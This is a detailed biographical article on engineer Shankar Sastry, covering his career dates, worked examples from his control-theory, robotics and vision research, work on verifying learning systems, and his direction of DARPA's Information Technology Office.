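# Shankar Sastry: control theorist, DARPA office director and Berkeley engineering dean

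## Education, early posts and the career in outline

S. Shankar Sastry is an electrical engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on the mathematics of software-controlled machines, such as robots and pilotless aircraft. Around 2000 he directed the Information Technology Office (ITO), which funded research like his, at the US Department of Defense's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). He later led the Berkeley department where he had trained and spent eleven years as dean of engineering.

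| Years | Post | Other dates in print |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–82 | Assistant professor, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | – |
| from 1982 or 1983 | Faculty member, Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences (EECS), Berkeley | – |
| 1994 | Gordon McKay Professor, Harvard University | – |
| 1996–99 | Director, Electronics Research Laboratory, Berkeley | – |
| 1999–2001 | Director, ITO, DARPA | "in 2000" |
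| January 2001–June 2004 | Chair, EECS, Berkeley | – |
| 2004 or 2005–2007 | Director, Center for Information Technology Research in the Interest of Society (CITRIS), shared by four University of California campuses | 2006–08 |
| July 2007–2018 | Dean of engineering, Berkeley | 2008–18 |
| from 2022 | Founding chancellor, Plaksha University, Mohali, India | – |

Most of these dates come from short biographies that Sastry or an employer supplied. The biographies share whole phrases, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence. For instance, the American Automatic Control Council's *S. Shankar Sastry* and CITRIS's *S. Shankar Sastry* list nearly the same research areas in nearly the same order. The few documents from the time are better evidence. The last row of the table is based on one of them, *University of California, Berkeley's dean appointed Plaksha University's founding chancellor*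 (Ranganath, 2022), which reported that appointment on November 3, 2022.

The American Automatic Control Council places Sastry at DARPA "in 2000", while the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Sosale Shankara Sastry* gives 1999–2001. Both fit *Snapshot of ITO for PITAC* (Sastry, 2000), a briefing he gave to a presidential advisory committee as the office's director on February 25, 2000. But the Council also reports that he ran the Electronics Research Laboratory until 1999 and became EECS chair in January 2001. The longer range is better because 2000 is just the one full calendar year between those two jobs. His DARPA service in 2001 therefore probably lasted a few weeks.

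Sources disagree on Sastry's dates at CITRIS. The centre's profile gives 2004–07, while a directory entry that CITRIS publishes under the same title gives 2005–07. *2010*, an award page from the Asian Pacific Fund, gives 2006 to 2008. That range can be set aside because it conflicts with both of the centre's pages and runs past July 1, 2007, when the Fund itself says Sastry became dean. There is no good way to choose between 2004 and 2005 as the starting year, though 2004 is at least possible because he gave up the EECS chair that June.

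The start of the deanship is easier to date. CITRIS's *Shankar Sastry Appointed Dean of Engineering* (2007), a notice dated July 23, 2007, congratulates him on his recent appointment. The Academy also gives 2007, and the Fund gives an exact day in that year. CITRIS's profile gives 2008, which looks like a mistake.

### Four ideas from control engineering

*Feedback control* means steering a system by measuring what it does and correcting its inputs. In a car's cruise control, a sensor measures the speed, and the controller compares it with the speed the driver chose and opens the throttle if the car is too slow. The controller doesn't need a map of the hills, because a hill shows up as a loss of speed. But a controller that reacts too strongly or too late makes the car overshoot the chosen speed, and the next correction overshoots in the other direction. Much of control theory consists of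 proving that a given design will not overshoot repeatedly in this way.

In a linear system, doubling the input doubles the output, and the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each. Engineers constantly use this rule to solve a hard problem in pieces and add up the results. A *nonlinear system* does not follow it. For example, turning a steering wheel twice as far at moderate speed makes the car turn roughly twice as sharply, but once the tyres begin to slide, more steering produces hardly any more turning.

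A *hybrid system* changes continuously within a mode and also switches between modes. One example is a room whose thermostat turns a heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21. With the heater off, the room temperature T obeys T' = −k(T − T₀), where T' is the rate of change of T, T₀ is the temperature outdoors and k measures how readily the house loses heat. With the heater on, the equation gains a constant heating term. At 20 degrees the room may be warming or cooling, so predicting what happens next requires knowing the mode as well as the temperature.

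An *embedded system* is a computer built into a physical device that it senses and controls. The anti-lock brake unit in a car, for example, reads the speed of each wheel and eases the brake on any wheel that is about to lock. In the 2000 briefing, Sastry described embedded computers as "interacting in hard real time with sensors and actuators". Actuators are the parts that move things, and "hard real time" means that a late answer counts as a failure even if it is correct. Embedded systems tend to involve feedback, nonlinearity and switching as well, and the brake unit has all three, since it is a feedback controller that acts on tyres with a nonlinear response and switches between modes.

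### From Bombay to a Berkeley doctorate

Sastry earned a B.Tech. in electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay in 1977 and won the President of India medal there, according to IIT Bombay's *Dr. Shankar Sastry*. The American Automatic Control Council lists it as a gold medal from 1977. He then earned three degrees at Berkeley, also according to IIT Bombay, with a master's in EECS in 1979, a master's in mathematics in 1980 and a doctorate in EECS in 1981.

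Charles Desoer, a circuit and control theorist at Berkeley, supervised Sastry's doctoral thesis, "Jump Behavior of Circuits and Systems". Academic Tree, an online genealogy of researchers, also lists Desoer as the supervisor in its entry *S. Shankar Sastry*.

### Why a circuit's state can leap

If you press a wall switch with smoothly increasing force, the lever barely moves at first, then snaps over. Some electronic circuits are designed to behave this way. *Differential Algebraic Equations of MOS Circuits and Jump Behavior* (Sarangapani, Thiessen and Mathis, 2012) works through three standard ones: the Schmitt trigger, whose output flips when the input crosses a threshold; the flip-flop, which can store one bit; and the multivibrator, which can serve as an oscillator.

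The ordinary equations for such a circuit do not cover the snap. They combine differential equations for the quantities that store energy (capacitor voltages and inductor currents) with algebraic equations for everything else, which the model treats as adjusting instantly. If the set of allowed states folds back on itself, the algebraic equations have several solutions, and standard simulation software fails. Real circuits never adjust instantly, because every wire has a little stray capacitance and inductance. *Hysteresis in electronic circuits* attributes hysteresis, a circuit's tendency to switch at different levels on the way up and on the way down, to these "parasitic" effects and not to the fixed characteristics of the components.

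Restoring the stray effects with a small coefficient ε (epsilon) in front turns the leap into a very fast but continuous movement, which becomes a true jump as ε shrinks to zero. Sarangapani and colleagues cite a 1981 paper by Sastry and Desoer for this view of a jump as a limit. An engineer who adds the small capacitors and inductors in the wrong places gets a simulation that runs but gives wrong answers about the transition.

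A standard example shows the mechanism. It is an illustration and does not come from the thesis. Take two quantities x and y that obey

y' = −x

εx' = y + x − x³

with ε small, say 0.01. Dividing the second equation by ε multiplies the rate of x by a hundred, so x is the fast variable and y the slow one.

If y is held fixed, x moves quickly to a value at which y + x − x³ = 0, which puts the state on the curve y = x³ − x. At y = 0 there are three such resting points: x = −1, 0 and 1. Their stability depends on the derivative of y + x − x³ with respect to x, which is 1 − 3x². At x = 1 the derivative is −2, so a small disturbance dies away. At x = 0 it is +1, so a disturbance grows. In general, a resting point is stable if |x| is greater than 1/√3, or about 0.577. The state behaves like a marble in a landscape with two dents and a hump between them, and changing y tilts the landscape.

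Now let y move, starting at x = 1, y = 0:

1. Because x is positive, y falls, and x slides along the curve with it. A theorem of Tihonov, which the lecture notes *Perturbation theory of dynamical systems* prove, guarantees that the state stays within a distance of order ε of the curve for as long as the resting points there remain safely stable.
2. At x = 0.577, where y = −0.385, the quantity 1 − 3x² reaches zero. The marble's dent has flattened out, and for any lower y there is no resting point nearby.
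3. At y = −0.385 the resting-point equation factors as (x − 0.577)²(x + 1.155) = 0. The only other resting point is x = −1.155, so x runs there while y barely changes.
4. With x negative, y rises, until the state reaches x = −0.577, y = 0.385 and jumps back to x = 1.155. Then the cycle repeats.

For ε = 0.01, x passes through zero in mid-jump at a speed of about 38. Just after it lands back on the curve, its speed is about 0.38.

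Katayama and Susuki (2024), in *Koopman Analysis of the Singularly-Perturbed van der Pol Oscillator*, studied the same system with x³/3 in place of x³. Multiplying both variables by the square root of three converts one version into the other without changing ε or the time scale, so their timings carry over. In the limit of zero ε, the jumps are instantaneous and a full cycle lasts 3 − 2 ln 2, or about 1.61 units of time. Their computed periods are 6.66 for ε = 1, 2.87 for ε = 0.1 and 1.91 for ε = 0.01. Even at ε = 0.01 the real cycle is nearly a fifth longer than the idealised one, and ε must be much smaller for the idealised cycle to match the timing than to match the path.

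In the limit, the circuit's motion is continuous between switches, like that of a system controlled by a thermostat. Here y corresponds to the temperature, with thresholds at −0.385 and 0.385, and the sign of x corresponds to the heater's state: y falls while x is positive and rises while x is negative. Knowing only that y = 0 is not enough to predict what comes next, just as knowing only that the room is at 20 degrees is not enough. Somebody chose the thermostat's switching rule, whereas the circuit's rule follows from its physics. *Introduction to hybrid systems* gives physical processes with non-smooth behaviour as one of three reasons to study hybrid systems, along with the design of technological systems and control over networks. Sastry was co-editing volumes on hybrid control by 1995. A natural guess is that he came to the subject through jumping circuits.

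### MIT, Berkeley and Harvard

Sastry began teaching at MIT as an assistant professor in 1980, a year before the date of his doctorate, and stayed until 1982. The best independent evidence of this period is an August 1981 report from MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, *Jump behavior of circuits and systems* (Sastry, Desoer and Varaiya, 1981). It has the same title as his thesis but was evidently short, with its bibliography on the fourth leaf.

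Sources differ on when he returned to Berkeley. CITRIS and the Asian Pacific Fund say he joined the faculty in 1983. But in November 1993 Galloni wrote in *Engineering Professor Tenured*, a report for the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson*, that Sastry had taught at Berkeley for 11 years, which points to 1982. A start in January 1983 would fit both accounts, since ten years and ten months rounds to eleven. Academic Tree lists a Berkeley doctoral student under him from 1982, but this is weak evidence for the earlier year because students often enrol before they have a supervisor.

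By 1993 he had built a robotics laboratory at Berkeley, and one of his latest projects treated the country's road transport as a system of intelligent vehicles. He had also worked abroad. IIT Bombay lists a research directorship at CNRS, the French national research centre, in Toulouse in the summer of 1991, and a contract professorship at Pisa.

In the first week of November 1993, Sastry accepted a tenured post in Harvard's Division of Applied Sciences. He was to start the following semester by teaching an undergraduate course on signals and systems. Roger Brockett, a senior control theorist there, told Galloni that Sastry was "one of the bright stars in the field". Sastry talked mostly about teaching. He said blackboard and chalk were good but needed tools to go with them, and he thought the barriers between engineering and subjects such as economics and public policy were coming down.

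Sastry's stay at Harvard was short. The American Automatic Control Council gives only 1994 as the date of his professorship there and has him directing the Electronics Research Laboratory at Berkeley from 1996, so he was back by then and perhaps much earlier. He had accepted a permanent job at Harvard, although IIT Bombay mentions it alongside his visiting posts and CITRIS leaves it out. An honorary master's degree from Harvard, also dated 1994, is listed among his distinctions. Harvard usually gives that degree to tenured professors who don't already have a Harvard degree, so it probably reflects the appointment rather than a separate honour. None of these biographies gives a reason for his return to Berkeley.

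## Research, textbooks and honours

The American Automatic Control Council credits Sastry with more than 300 technical papers and nine books by the mid-2000s. Five books published between 1989 and 2016 cover most of his research, and four of them have one of his former doctoral students as a co-author. Much of the research concerns proofs that a controlled machine will behave as its designer wants, and the exact conditions those proofs need.

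### Learning an unknown parameter

An adaptive controller adjusts itself to a machine whose properties the designer does not fully know, such as an aircraft that gets lighter as it burns fuel. A central problem is to tell whether the controller has found the true values of the unknown properties or only seems to have. *Adaptive Control* (1989), by Sastry and Marc Bodson, sets out the theory for graduate students and practising engineers. Dover republished the book in 2011, and Bodson offers a free scan of the original.

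In the simplest case, a device multiplies its input u by an unknown gain θ. The controller holds an estimate of θ, and φ is the error in that estimate. The controller cannot observe φ directly. It can only compare the output it predicted with the output it got, and the difference is φu. A standard rule corrects the estimate in proportion to that difference, to u and to a chosen learning rate γ, which gives

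φ' = −γu²φ

and therefore

φ(t) = φ(0) · exp(−γ × the integral of u² from 0 to t).

So the gain error φ goes to zero only if the integral of u² grows without limit. Suppose the input is u = e^(−t) and γ = 1. The integral of e^(−2t) from t = 0 onward is ½, and e^(−½) is about 0.61, so the gain error never falls below 61% of its starting value. The prediction error φu still goes to zero, because u does. An engineer who watched only the predictions would wrongly conclude that the controller had found the gain. With a steady input of u = 1, the gain error falls below 1% of its starting value in about 4.6 units of time.

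*Persistent excitation* is the condition that rules out the bad case. For one parameter, it means that the integral of u² over every window of some fixed length T is at least some fixed α > 0. The error then shrinks by a factor of at least e^(γα) over each window, so it decays exponentially.

With several unknowns, the input has to vary as well as be large. For example, a car with unknown mass m and drag coefficient c obeys mv' = F − cv, where F is the engine's force and v is the speed. At any constant speed, however high, v' is zero, so the controller can calculate c from F and v but has to change the car's speed to estimate m.

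That is awkward in practice, since passengers want a steady speed. Sastry and Bodson cover both parameter convergence and robustness, which are connected. If the input leaves some combination of parameters undetermined, a small persistent disturbance can shift the estimate of that combination a long way before anything visibly goes wrong.

### Robot arms and parallel parking

*A Mathematical Introduction to Robotic Manipulation* (1994), which Sastry wrote with Richard Murray and Zexiang Li, describes the position of a robot's hand as a product of simple motions, one for each joint. For example, a flat arm with two one-metre links might start stretched out, with its shoulder at (0, 0), elbow at (1, 0) and hand at (2, 0). If both joints turn 90 degrees anticlockwise, turning the hand about the elbow takes it to (1, 1), and then turning it about the shoulder takes it to (−1, 1). The elbow's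 turn is applied first because it doesn't move the shoulder's axis. In three dimensions, each turn is written as the exponential of a matrix, and the engineer needs only the joint axes in one reference posture, not a separate coordinate system for every link.

A car can't slide sideways, but a driver can still get it into any position in an empty car park. Engineers call such a restriction *nonholonomic* because it limits the car's velocity at each moment but not the positions it can eventually reach. In *Nonholonomic Motion Planning* (1993), Murray and Sastry showed how to steer many such systems with sine waves. They built on work by Roger Brockett of Harvard, who had found that the inputs requiring the least control effort for a basic class of these systems were sinusoids.

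The smallest example has three variables and two controls:

x1' = u1

x2' = u2

x3' = x2·u1

Nobody controls x3 directly. Apply u1 = a sin ωt and u2 = b cos ωt, starting with all three variables at zero.

1. Integrating u1 gives x1 = (a/ω)(1 − cos ωt), which is back at zero after one period of 2π/ω.
2. Integrating u2 gives x2 = (b/ω) sin ωt, which is also back at zero.
3. Multiplying x2 by u1 gives x3' = (ab/ω) sin² ωt, which is never negative.
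4. The average of sin² over a period is ½, so x3 has moved by (ab/ω) × ½ × (2π/ω) = πab/ω².

Over one period, the point (x1, x2) traces an ellipse with half-axes a/ω and b/ω. The shift in x3 equals the ellipse's area, πab/ω². Doubling the frequency halves both axes, which cuts the shift to a quarter.

For parallel parking, x1 represents the distance along the kerb, x2 the car's heading and x3 its sideways position. At small angles, the sideways speed is the heading times the forward speed, which is the third equation. In the first half of the cycle, the car rolls forward with its nose towards the kerb. In the second half, it reverses with its nose pointing away, so the tail moves towards the kerb. Both halves bring the car closer to the kerb, and it finishes parallel to where it started.

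A real car has a fourth variable, the steering angle, because turning the steering wheel changes the heading only while the car rolls. Murray and Sastry handled this with inputs at different frequencies. In their simplified equations, u1 = a sin t and u2 = b cos 2t shift the last variable by πa²b/4 over one period of 2π and return the others to their starting values. Their manoeuvre therefore sets the forward position and steering angle first, then corrects the heading, then moves the car sideways. Real cars do not fit the simplified equations exactly, so Murray and Sastry adjusted the size of the waves to compensate.

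The same method turns a hopping robot in mid-air, where conservation of angular momentum constrains its motion as wheels constrain a car's. In one case with a heavy leg, swinging and extending the leg through a single cycle turned the body by 1.47 radians (84 degrees), in agreement with a simulation. The project had started with the problem of parking a car with any number of trailers, which was still open in 1993. Dawn Tilbury, Murray and Sastry published a method for it in 1995.

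### States from which a crash is unavoidable

Steering theory is used to find an input that takes a system to a goal. Proving that a system will settle down from any starting point requires other tools, which are a main subject of *Nonlinear Systems* (1999), a book Sastry wrote alone. The best known is the Lyapunov function, a quantity that acts like energy and can only fall. For example, the linear approximation of x' = −x³ at zero is x' = 0, which doesn't show whether x settles at zero. But V = x² changes at the rate −2x⁴, which is negative everywhere except at zero, so one can conclude without solving the equation that x must shrink towards zero.

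*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety certificate as a function whose existence proves that a system can stay safe, and compares it to a Lyapunov function. Sastry worked on such proofs for hybrid systems in the 1990s with Claire Tomlin, John Lygeros and George Pappas. They aimed to compute every state from which a system could no longer avoid a collision. For example, a car that travels at 20 metres a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If a wall is 30 metres ahead, the car can no longer avoid hitting it.

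*A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems* (Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry, 2000) treated controller design as a game between the controller and its environment, which is everything it doesn't control. For a machine with finitely many states, the method starts with the set of all currently safe states. It removes any state in which the environment can respond to every controller action by moving the machine outside the set, then repeats this with the smaller set until no more states can be removed. The remaining states are the largest set in which the controller can keep the machine forever.

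A moving vehicle has infinitely many states, so the method uses a differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, to rule out the unsafe ones. Its solution gives each state a value, which is the smallest future clearance from danger under the best control and the worst disturbance. If the value is negative, the controller cannot guarantee safety. If it is positive, the controller may take any action, and at zero it must take the safest one. Tomlin and colleagues call this the least restrictive controller because it lets designers pursue comfort or fuel economy until the value reaches zero.

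In one of their examples, platoon A of automated cars follows platoon B on a motorway. A can brake at 5 metres per second squared and B at 6. Cars inside a platoon may bump each other in an emergency, which can raise the speed of A's leader, or lower that of B's last car, by up to 3 metres a second. In the worst case, both bumps happen at once and B brakes as hard as it can. If both platoons start at 30 metres a second, A's leader needs 33²/10 = 108.9 metres to stop and B's last car needs 27²/12 = 60.8. Platoon A must therefore begin to brake fully when the gap falls to about 48 metres, compared with 15 metres if there were no bumps.

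In *Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Management*, Tomlin, Pappas and Sastry computed the largest set of starting positions from which an avoidance manoeuvre is provably safe. In the 2000 version, two aircraft each turn right, fly a half circle and resume their course, and the computation determines how far apart they must be when they begin.

A third example, an autopilot for a DC-8, revealed a flaw in the hybrid model. The algorithm classified the whole range of permitted speeds and climb angles as safe, although earlier calculations had found corners of that range where no setting of throttle and pitch would keep the aircraft within it. The model allowed the autopilot to switch modes infinitely many times in zero time, and so to stay within the range in theory. Tomlin and colleagues proposed requiring a minimum time in each mode. Like all proofs of this kind, theirs apply only to the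 model, which can be wrong about the real aircraft.

Adding variables soon makes the computation too large. A computer solves the equation on a grid of points. The two-aircraft example used about 90,000 points, 300 along each of two axes, and each pass took about 75 minutes on a 300-megahertz workstation. A third variable at the same resolution would raise the count to 27 million and the time to about 16 days. A fourth would raise the time to nearly 13 years. Faster machines help only a little, and Wang and colleagues put the practical limit of grid methods at roughly six variables. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) presents a method for hybrid systems that still requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of continuous variables.

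Neural networks can avoid the need for a grid. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, trained one on an eight-variable vehicle model and used it on a full-size car near the limit of its grip. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports an experiment with a much larger input, of more than 16,000 values, on a physical model car. However, a network only approximates the true solution, and Wang and colleagues warn that the guarantee does not automatically carry over. If the network places the edge of the safe set too far out, the controller brakes too late.

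### Shape and motion from images

A controller also has to find out where things are. *An Invitation to 3-D Vision* (2003), by Yi Ma, Stefano Soatto, Jana Košecká and Sastry, explains how to recover the shape of a scene and the movement of a camera from ordinary pictures. If two pictures show the same point, the two lines of sight to it and the line between the camera positions must lie in one plane. Written as an equation, this is

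x₂ᵀ E x₁ = 0

where x₁ and x₂ are the point's positions in the two pictures and the matrix E depends only on how the camera moved. Eight matched points in general position are enough to find E with linear algebra, and the depths follow. The absolute size of the scene does not, since a model village filmed from close up can give the same pictures as a real one filmed from far away. Sastry's vision research had already won the David Marr Prize for the best paper at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 1999.

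*Generalized Principal Component Analysis* (2016), which Sastry wrote with René Vidal and Ma, deals with data from several sources at once, such as points on two cars moving independently through a video. Ordinary principal component analysis fits one line or plane to a set of points. Fitting several is harder because finding each plane requires knowing which points belong to it, which in turn depends on knowing the planes.

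Algebra can fit several lines to data without first knowing which point belongs to which line. Suppose the points lie on the lines y = x and y = −2x. Every point then satisfies (y − x)(y + 2x) = 0, or y² + xy − 2x² = 0, and a computer can fit those coefficients to the whole data set. The gradient of the fitted polynomial at any point is perpendicular to that point's own line, so the points can be grouped by line. The same method can use recorded measurements to separate the modes of a hybrid system. It is sensitive to noise, and the number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of planes or dimensions.

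### Verifying systems that learn

These vision problems have mathematically defined correct answers, but a self-driving car depends on judgments that have no such definition, such as whether an object is a pedestrian. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry asked what it would take to extend formal verification, the mathematical proof that a design meets a stated requirement, to machines that rely on such judgments. They wrote the first version for a workshop on AI safety and control and revised it in October 2017. The journal version, "Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence", came out in July 2022, and Sanjit Seshia discusses it in a CACM video, *toward verified ai*.

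A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. It determines whether the property holds, and usually gives a counterexample if it doesn't. Seshia and colleagues found five challenges and proposed a response to each. The journal version expands the responses into fifteen principles, three for each challenge.

| Challenge | Why it is hard | Proposed principle |
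|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | Nobody can list every relevant feature of rush-hour traffic | Work out which assumptions the proof needs, monitor them while the system runs, and gather data actively |
| Formal specification | Tasks such as recognising people have no precise definition | Specify the behaviour of the whole system, use numerical measures, and infer likely specifications for the parts |
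| Modelling systems that learn | Networks are very large and may change with new data | Build simpler abstractions and have the learner explain its predictions |
| Computing power and algorithms | Many of the questions are undecidable, even for simple hybrid systems | Use randomised tests and numerical searches for failures |
| Correct-by-construction design | Proofs at design time cannot cover every situation | Train against counterexamples and add checks and backups at run time |

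As part of this programme, Seshia and colleagues recommend computing a safe region in advance, for instance by reachability analysis, and letting a learning algorithm tune the controller only inside it. The least restrictive controller from the 1990s safety work has the same structure, but uses comfort and fuel goals instead of a learning algorithm to choose the control inside the safe region.

Specification is the main difficulty, because a proof has to show that a system meets a stated requirement. Seshia and colleagues suggested leaving the recognition network without a full specification and instead requiring the car to keep a minimum distance from every object. That requirement is easy to write in mathematics and does not mention the network. But if the network misses a cyclist, the car's own measurements may show that it has kept its distance when it hasn't. A proof must therefore model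 what the camera sees and how the network errs, which moves much of the problem from specification to environment modelling. This is still progress, because engineers don't have to define a cyclist before searching for scenes in which the whole car fails.

A decade later, safety requirements for physical systems with learned parts still rarely arrive as complete formal specifications, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). The paper proposes that large AI models draft candidate specifications, to be corrected through logical checks, tests and human review. Drafting already takes less effort in ordinary software. *Specula* (2026) presents a fully autonomous system in which AI agents write formal specifications for system code and use them to look for bugs. Those drafts can be compared with the code, which is itself a precise text, but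 a street scene has no such text to compare a draft with.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies of agents built on large language models, reports that automatic translation from English into logic usually produces well-formed formulas, but that these often differ in meaning from the original requirement. A proof of the wrong formula would give false assurance, which is a reason for caution about drafts in general. The survey rates run-time monitoring as the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production, though its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead. It also cites an experiment in which blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task. The fifth principle, with its run-time checks, is therefore the furthest along in practical use, while the second still lacks a general method.

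### Honours and doctoral students

Sastry received the Donald P. Eckman Award, the American Automatic Control Council's prize for young researchers, in 1990, the year after *Adaptive Control* appeared. The National Academy of Engineering elected him in 2001 "for pioneering contributions to the design of hybrid and embedded systems". The citation fits his work on aircraft and automated cars but does not mention adaptive control, robotics or vision. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him in 2004 and lists him under engineering and technology.

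In 2005, Sastry received the American Automatic Control Council's John R. Ragazzini Award for education in control. In 2021, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers awarded him the Rufus Oldenburger Medal for lifetime achievement in automatic control.

By the mid-2000s more than 50 students had finished doctorates under Sastry, according to the Council. Several appear above as co-authors. Bodson became a professor at the University of Utah and Murray at the California Institute of Technology. Tomlin taught at Stanford, won a MacArthur Fellowship in 2006 and joined the Berkeley faculty, while Lygeros went to ETH Zurich and Pappas to the University of Pennsylvania. Dorsa Sadigh, whom Sastry supervised with Seshia, leads a robotics group at Stanford. Li went to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where he taught Frank Wang and became an early backer of Wang's drone company,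 DJI.

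## Directing DARPA's Information Technology Office

At DARPA, Sastry moved from doing research to funding it. The agency runs no laboratories. It brings in specialists for a few years at a time to fund work at universities and companies. ITO funded computing research, with projects ranging from speech recognition to the software in fighter aircraft.

### Who decides and who gets the money

New programmes at DARPA usually start with a programme manager, who picks a technical goal, argues for a budget, invites proposals and recommends which ones to fund. The office director recruits these managers, chooses which of their ideas to back and divides the office's budget among them. The agency's director has the final say. Frank Fernandez, the director in 2000, told a Senate subcommittee that DARPA had a "bottoms-up approach to creating programs" (*Statement by Frank Fernandez*, 2000). He also consulted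 his office directors on strategy for the whole agency.

Sastry's top priority was hiring. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities lend staff to the federal government, already worked well for recruiting academics. A 1998 law had cut the wait between accepting a job and starting it for people from industry, from four to ten months down to 21 to 47 days.

ITO usually funded people through a military contracting office, which signed the contract and handled the payments. DARPA called this office the "agent" in its contract list for fiscal 2000.

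| Recipient | Programme | Agent | Committed in fiscal 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeywell | Software Enabled Control | Air Force Research Laboratory | $479,504 |
| Georgia Tech | Software Enabled Control | Air Force Research Laboratory | $455,103 |
| Carnegie Mellon | Expeditions | US Army Intelligence Center | $285,447 |
| Berkeley | Expeditions | US Army Intelligence Center | $207,561 |
| Berkeley | Model-Based Integration of Embedded Software | Air Force Research Laboratory | $970,800 |

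These sums cover one year, and a contract could run for several. Both Expeditions payments went through contracts with 1996 numbers, so ITO seems to have added the new work to existing agreements. Berkeley was Sastry's university. The list doesn't identify who selected the recipients, and US law generally bars officials from decisions that affect their own employer's finances.

### What the office was for

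In a February 2000 briefing to the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee, Sastry described ITO's mission as "Superiority of Armed Forces through Revolutionary Advances" in five areas: high-performance computing and communications devices, networking and information assurance, embedded software, user interfaces, and ubiquitous computing (computers spread throughout people's surroundings). He sorted the programmes into five groups.

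| Group | Examples of its work |
|---|---|
| Intelligent software | Spoken dialogue with computers; finding and translating foreign-language documents |
| High-performance computing components | Faster access to memory; lower energy use |
| Networking and distributed systems | Faster internet technology; networks of small sensors |
| Autonomous and embedded systems | Robots that learn; flight control; tools for writing embedded software |
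| Information survivability | Networks that tolerate attacks; secure sharing between coalition partners |

The Expeditions and a set of small exploratory projects called seedlings cut across these groups.

Sastry's list of hard problems was much wider than his own research. He wanted design tools that could balance the energy a battery-powered sensor uses to process its measurements against the energy it uses to transmit them for another computer to process. He also wanted wireless networks that would survive jamming, software for optical networks, and ways to control genetic circuits in cells. One of the more speculative entries was a link between computer memory and human memory.

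### The argument about embedded software

Embedded software took up more of the briefing than any other subject. Engineers had once given an aircraft's radar, radio and navigation separate electronics, but software now tied such systems together. Sastry put the cost of this integration at 40 to 50%, presumably of a system's total development cost, but gave no source. His examples of integration problems were the Crusader howitzer and the F-22 fighter, whose subsystems had separately designed real-time software with separate schedules. Nobody knew how the subsystems would behave together, and the results were large cost overruns and poor performance.

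Programmers normally rely on *composability*, meaning that parts that work separately also work together. Sastry then argued that "cost-cutting physical constraints destroy composability", because modules compete for the same processor, memory and power.

A small example, which isn't from the briefing, shows how this happens. Program A needs 2 milliseconds of processor time in every 5, and program B needs 4 in every 7. Each works on its own processor. Together they need 40% + 57% = 97% of a processor's time, so an engineer might save money by putting both on one. Suppose A always goes first because it runs more often:

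1. A runs from 0 to 2 milliseconds.
2. B runs from 2 to 5, and has then had 3 of the 4 milliseconds it needs.
3. A becomes due again and runs from 5 to 7.
4. B's deadline arrives at 7 with a millisecond of work still to do.

Neither program contains a mistake. If the processor instead ran whichever program had the nearest deadline, B would finish at 6 and A at 8, both in time. So whether B is correct depends on a scheduling rule that isn't in B's code.

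Changes to the system make this worse. A new sensor, for example, may deliver data faster, which changes how much processor time one program needs and therefore the timing of others. Sastry described such constraints as scattered all over the software. He wanted engineers to write them down so that tools could trace the effects of a change.

Two ITO programmes took up this idea. In Model-Based Integration of Embedded Software, engineers would describe the system in models, and generators would produce the code that joined its parts. Fernandez wanted it to cut the lifetime cost of embedded software tenfold. Program Composition for Embedded Systems would let programmers write the main calculation separately from concerns such as synchronisation, fault tolerance and security, and a tool called a weaver would combine them.

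The last step concerned large networks of devices whose members and connections change while they run. An engineer can check a fixed design before delivery, but not every arrangement that such a network might later take. The task would therefore change from "getting it right" to "keeping it right", with software that monitors and repairs the system during use. He later recommended run-time checks for machines that learn, which follow the same idea.

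He compared this with a European design for cars, the Time-Triggered Architecture, which gives every component fixed time slots on a shared connection. Fixed slots restore composability, since a component can't take another's turn. But they waste capacity and work poorly in a system that must react to unexpected events.

Sastry gave three reasons to expect progress. Hybrid systems theory offered a way to verify software and physical behaviour together, and code generators had improved. Researchers had also found sharp thresholds in problems that are generally very hard for computers to solve. As the number of constraints per variable passes the threshold, these problems go from usually having many solutions to usually having none. Solving them takes the most computation near the threshold, so engineers might learn to avoid that region.

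DARPA could not pay for all this alone, and toolmakers could not survive on defence customers alone. Sastry planned for DARPA to provide seed money and test the tools on open military platforms, while carmakers and other industries helped to shape them. He was arguing for more money for his own field, so it matters more that the source for the cost figure is missing.

### Software Enabled Control

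Software Enabled Control (SEC) applied these ideas to aircraft. In the preface to a book on the programme, Samad and Balas (2002) write that Helen Gill and David Tennenhouse, Sastry's predecessor as office director, "envisioned and initiated" it, and they credit Sastry and John Bay with supporting and leading it afterwards. Honeywell's SEC contract confirms that the programme began before Sastry arrived in 1999. US defence contract numbers include the fiscal year of issue, which for this contract was 1998.

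The technical goal was to let an aircraft change its own behaviour in flight, for example by switching modes when a part failed or a threat appeared. Each switch is risky because the new controller takes over mid-manoeuvre. Fernandez wanted methods for controlling these transitions, and listed the F-22, the Joint Strike Fighter and upgrades to older aircraft among the possible uses.

All the research groups would use one piece of software, the Open Control Platform. *Open Control Platform*, a chapter of the same book, explains that the software separates control programs from the machine they run on. It schedules the programs and passes messages between them, so a research group can develop a controller in simulation and then move it to an aircraft. In the briefing, Sastry promised an open-source prototype, coordinated flights by highly autonomous aircraft and live demonstrations.

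The main fixed-wing flights took place in June 2004, more than three years after he left. Boeing (2004), which built the platform, flew a modified T-33 jet trainer with a piloted F-15E at Edwards Air Force Base in California. An officer in the F-15E's back seat gave the T-33 its tasks, with no controller on the ground. *UAV as a Reliable Wingman*, by Waydo, Hauser and colleagues, describes tests in which the T-33 held formation while an F-15 pilot manoeuvred, and tests of what happened after the fast data link was lost.

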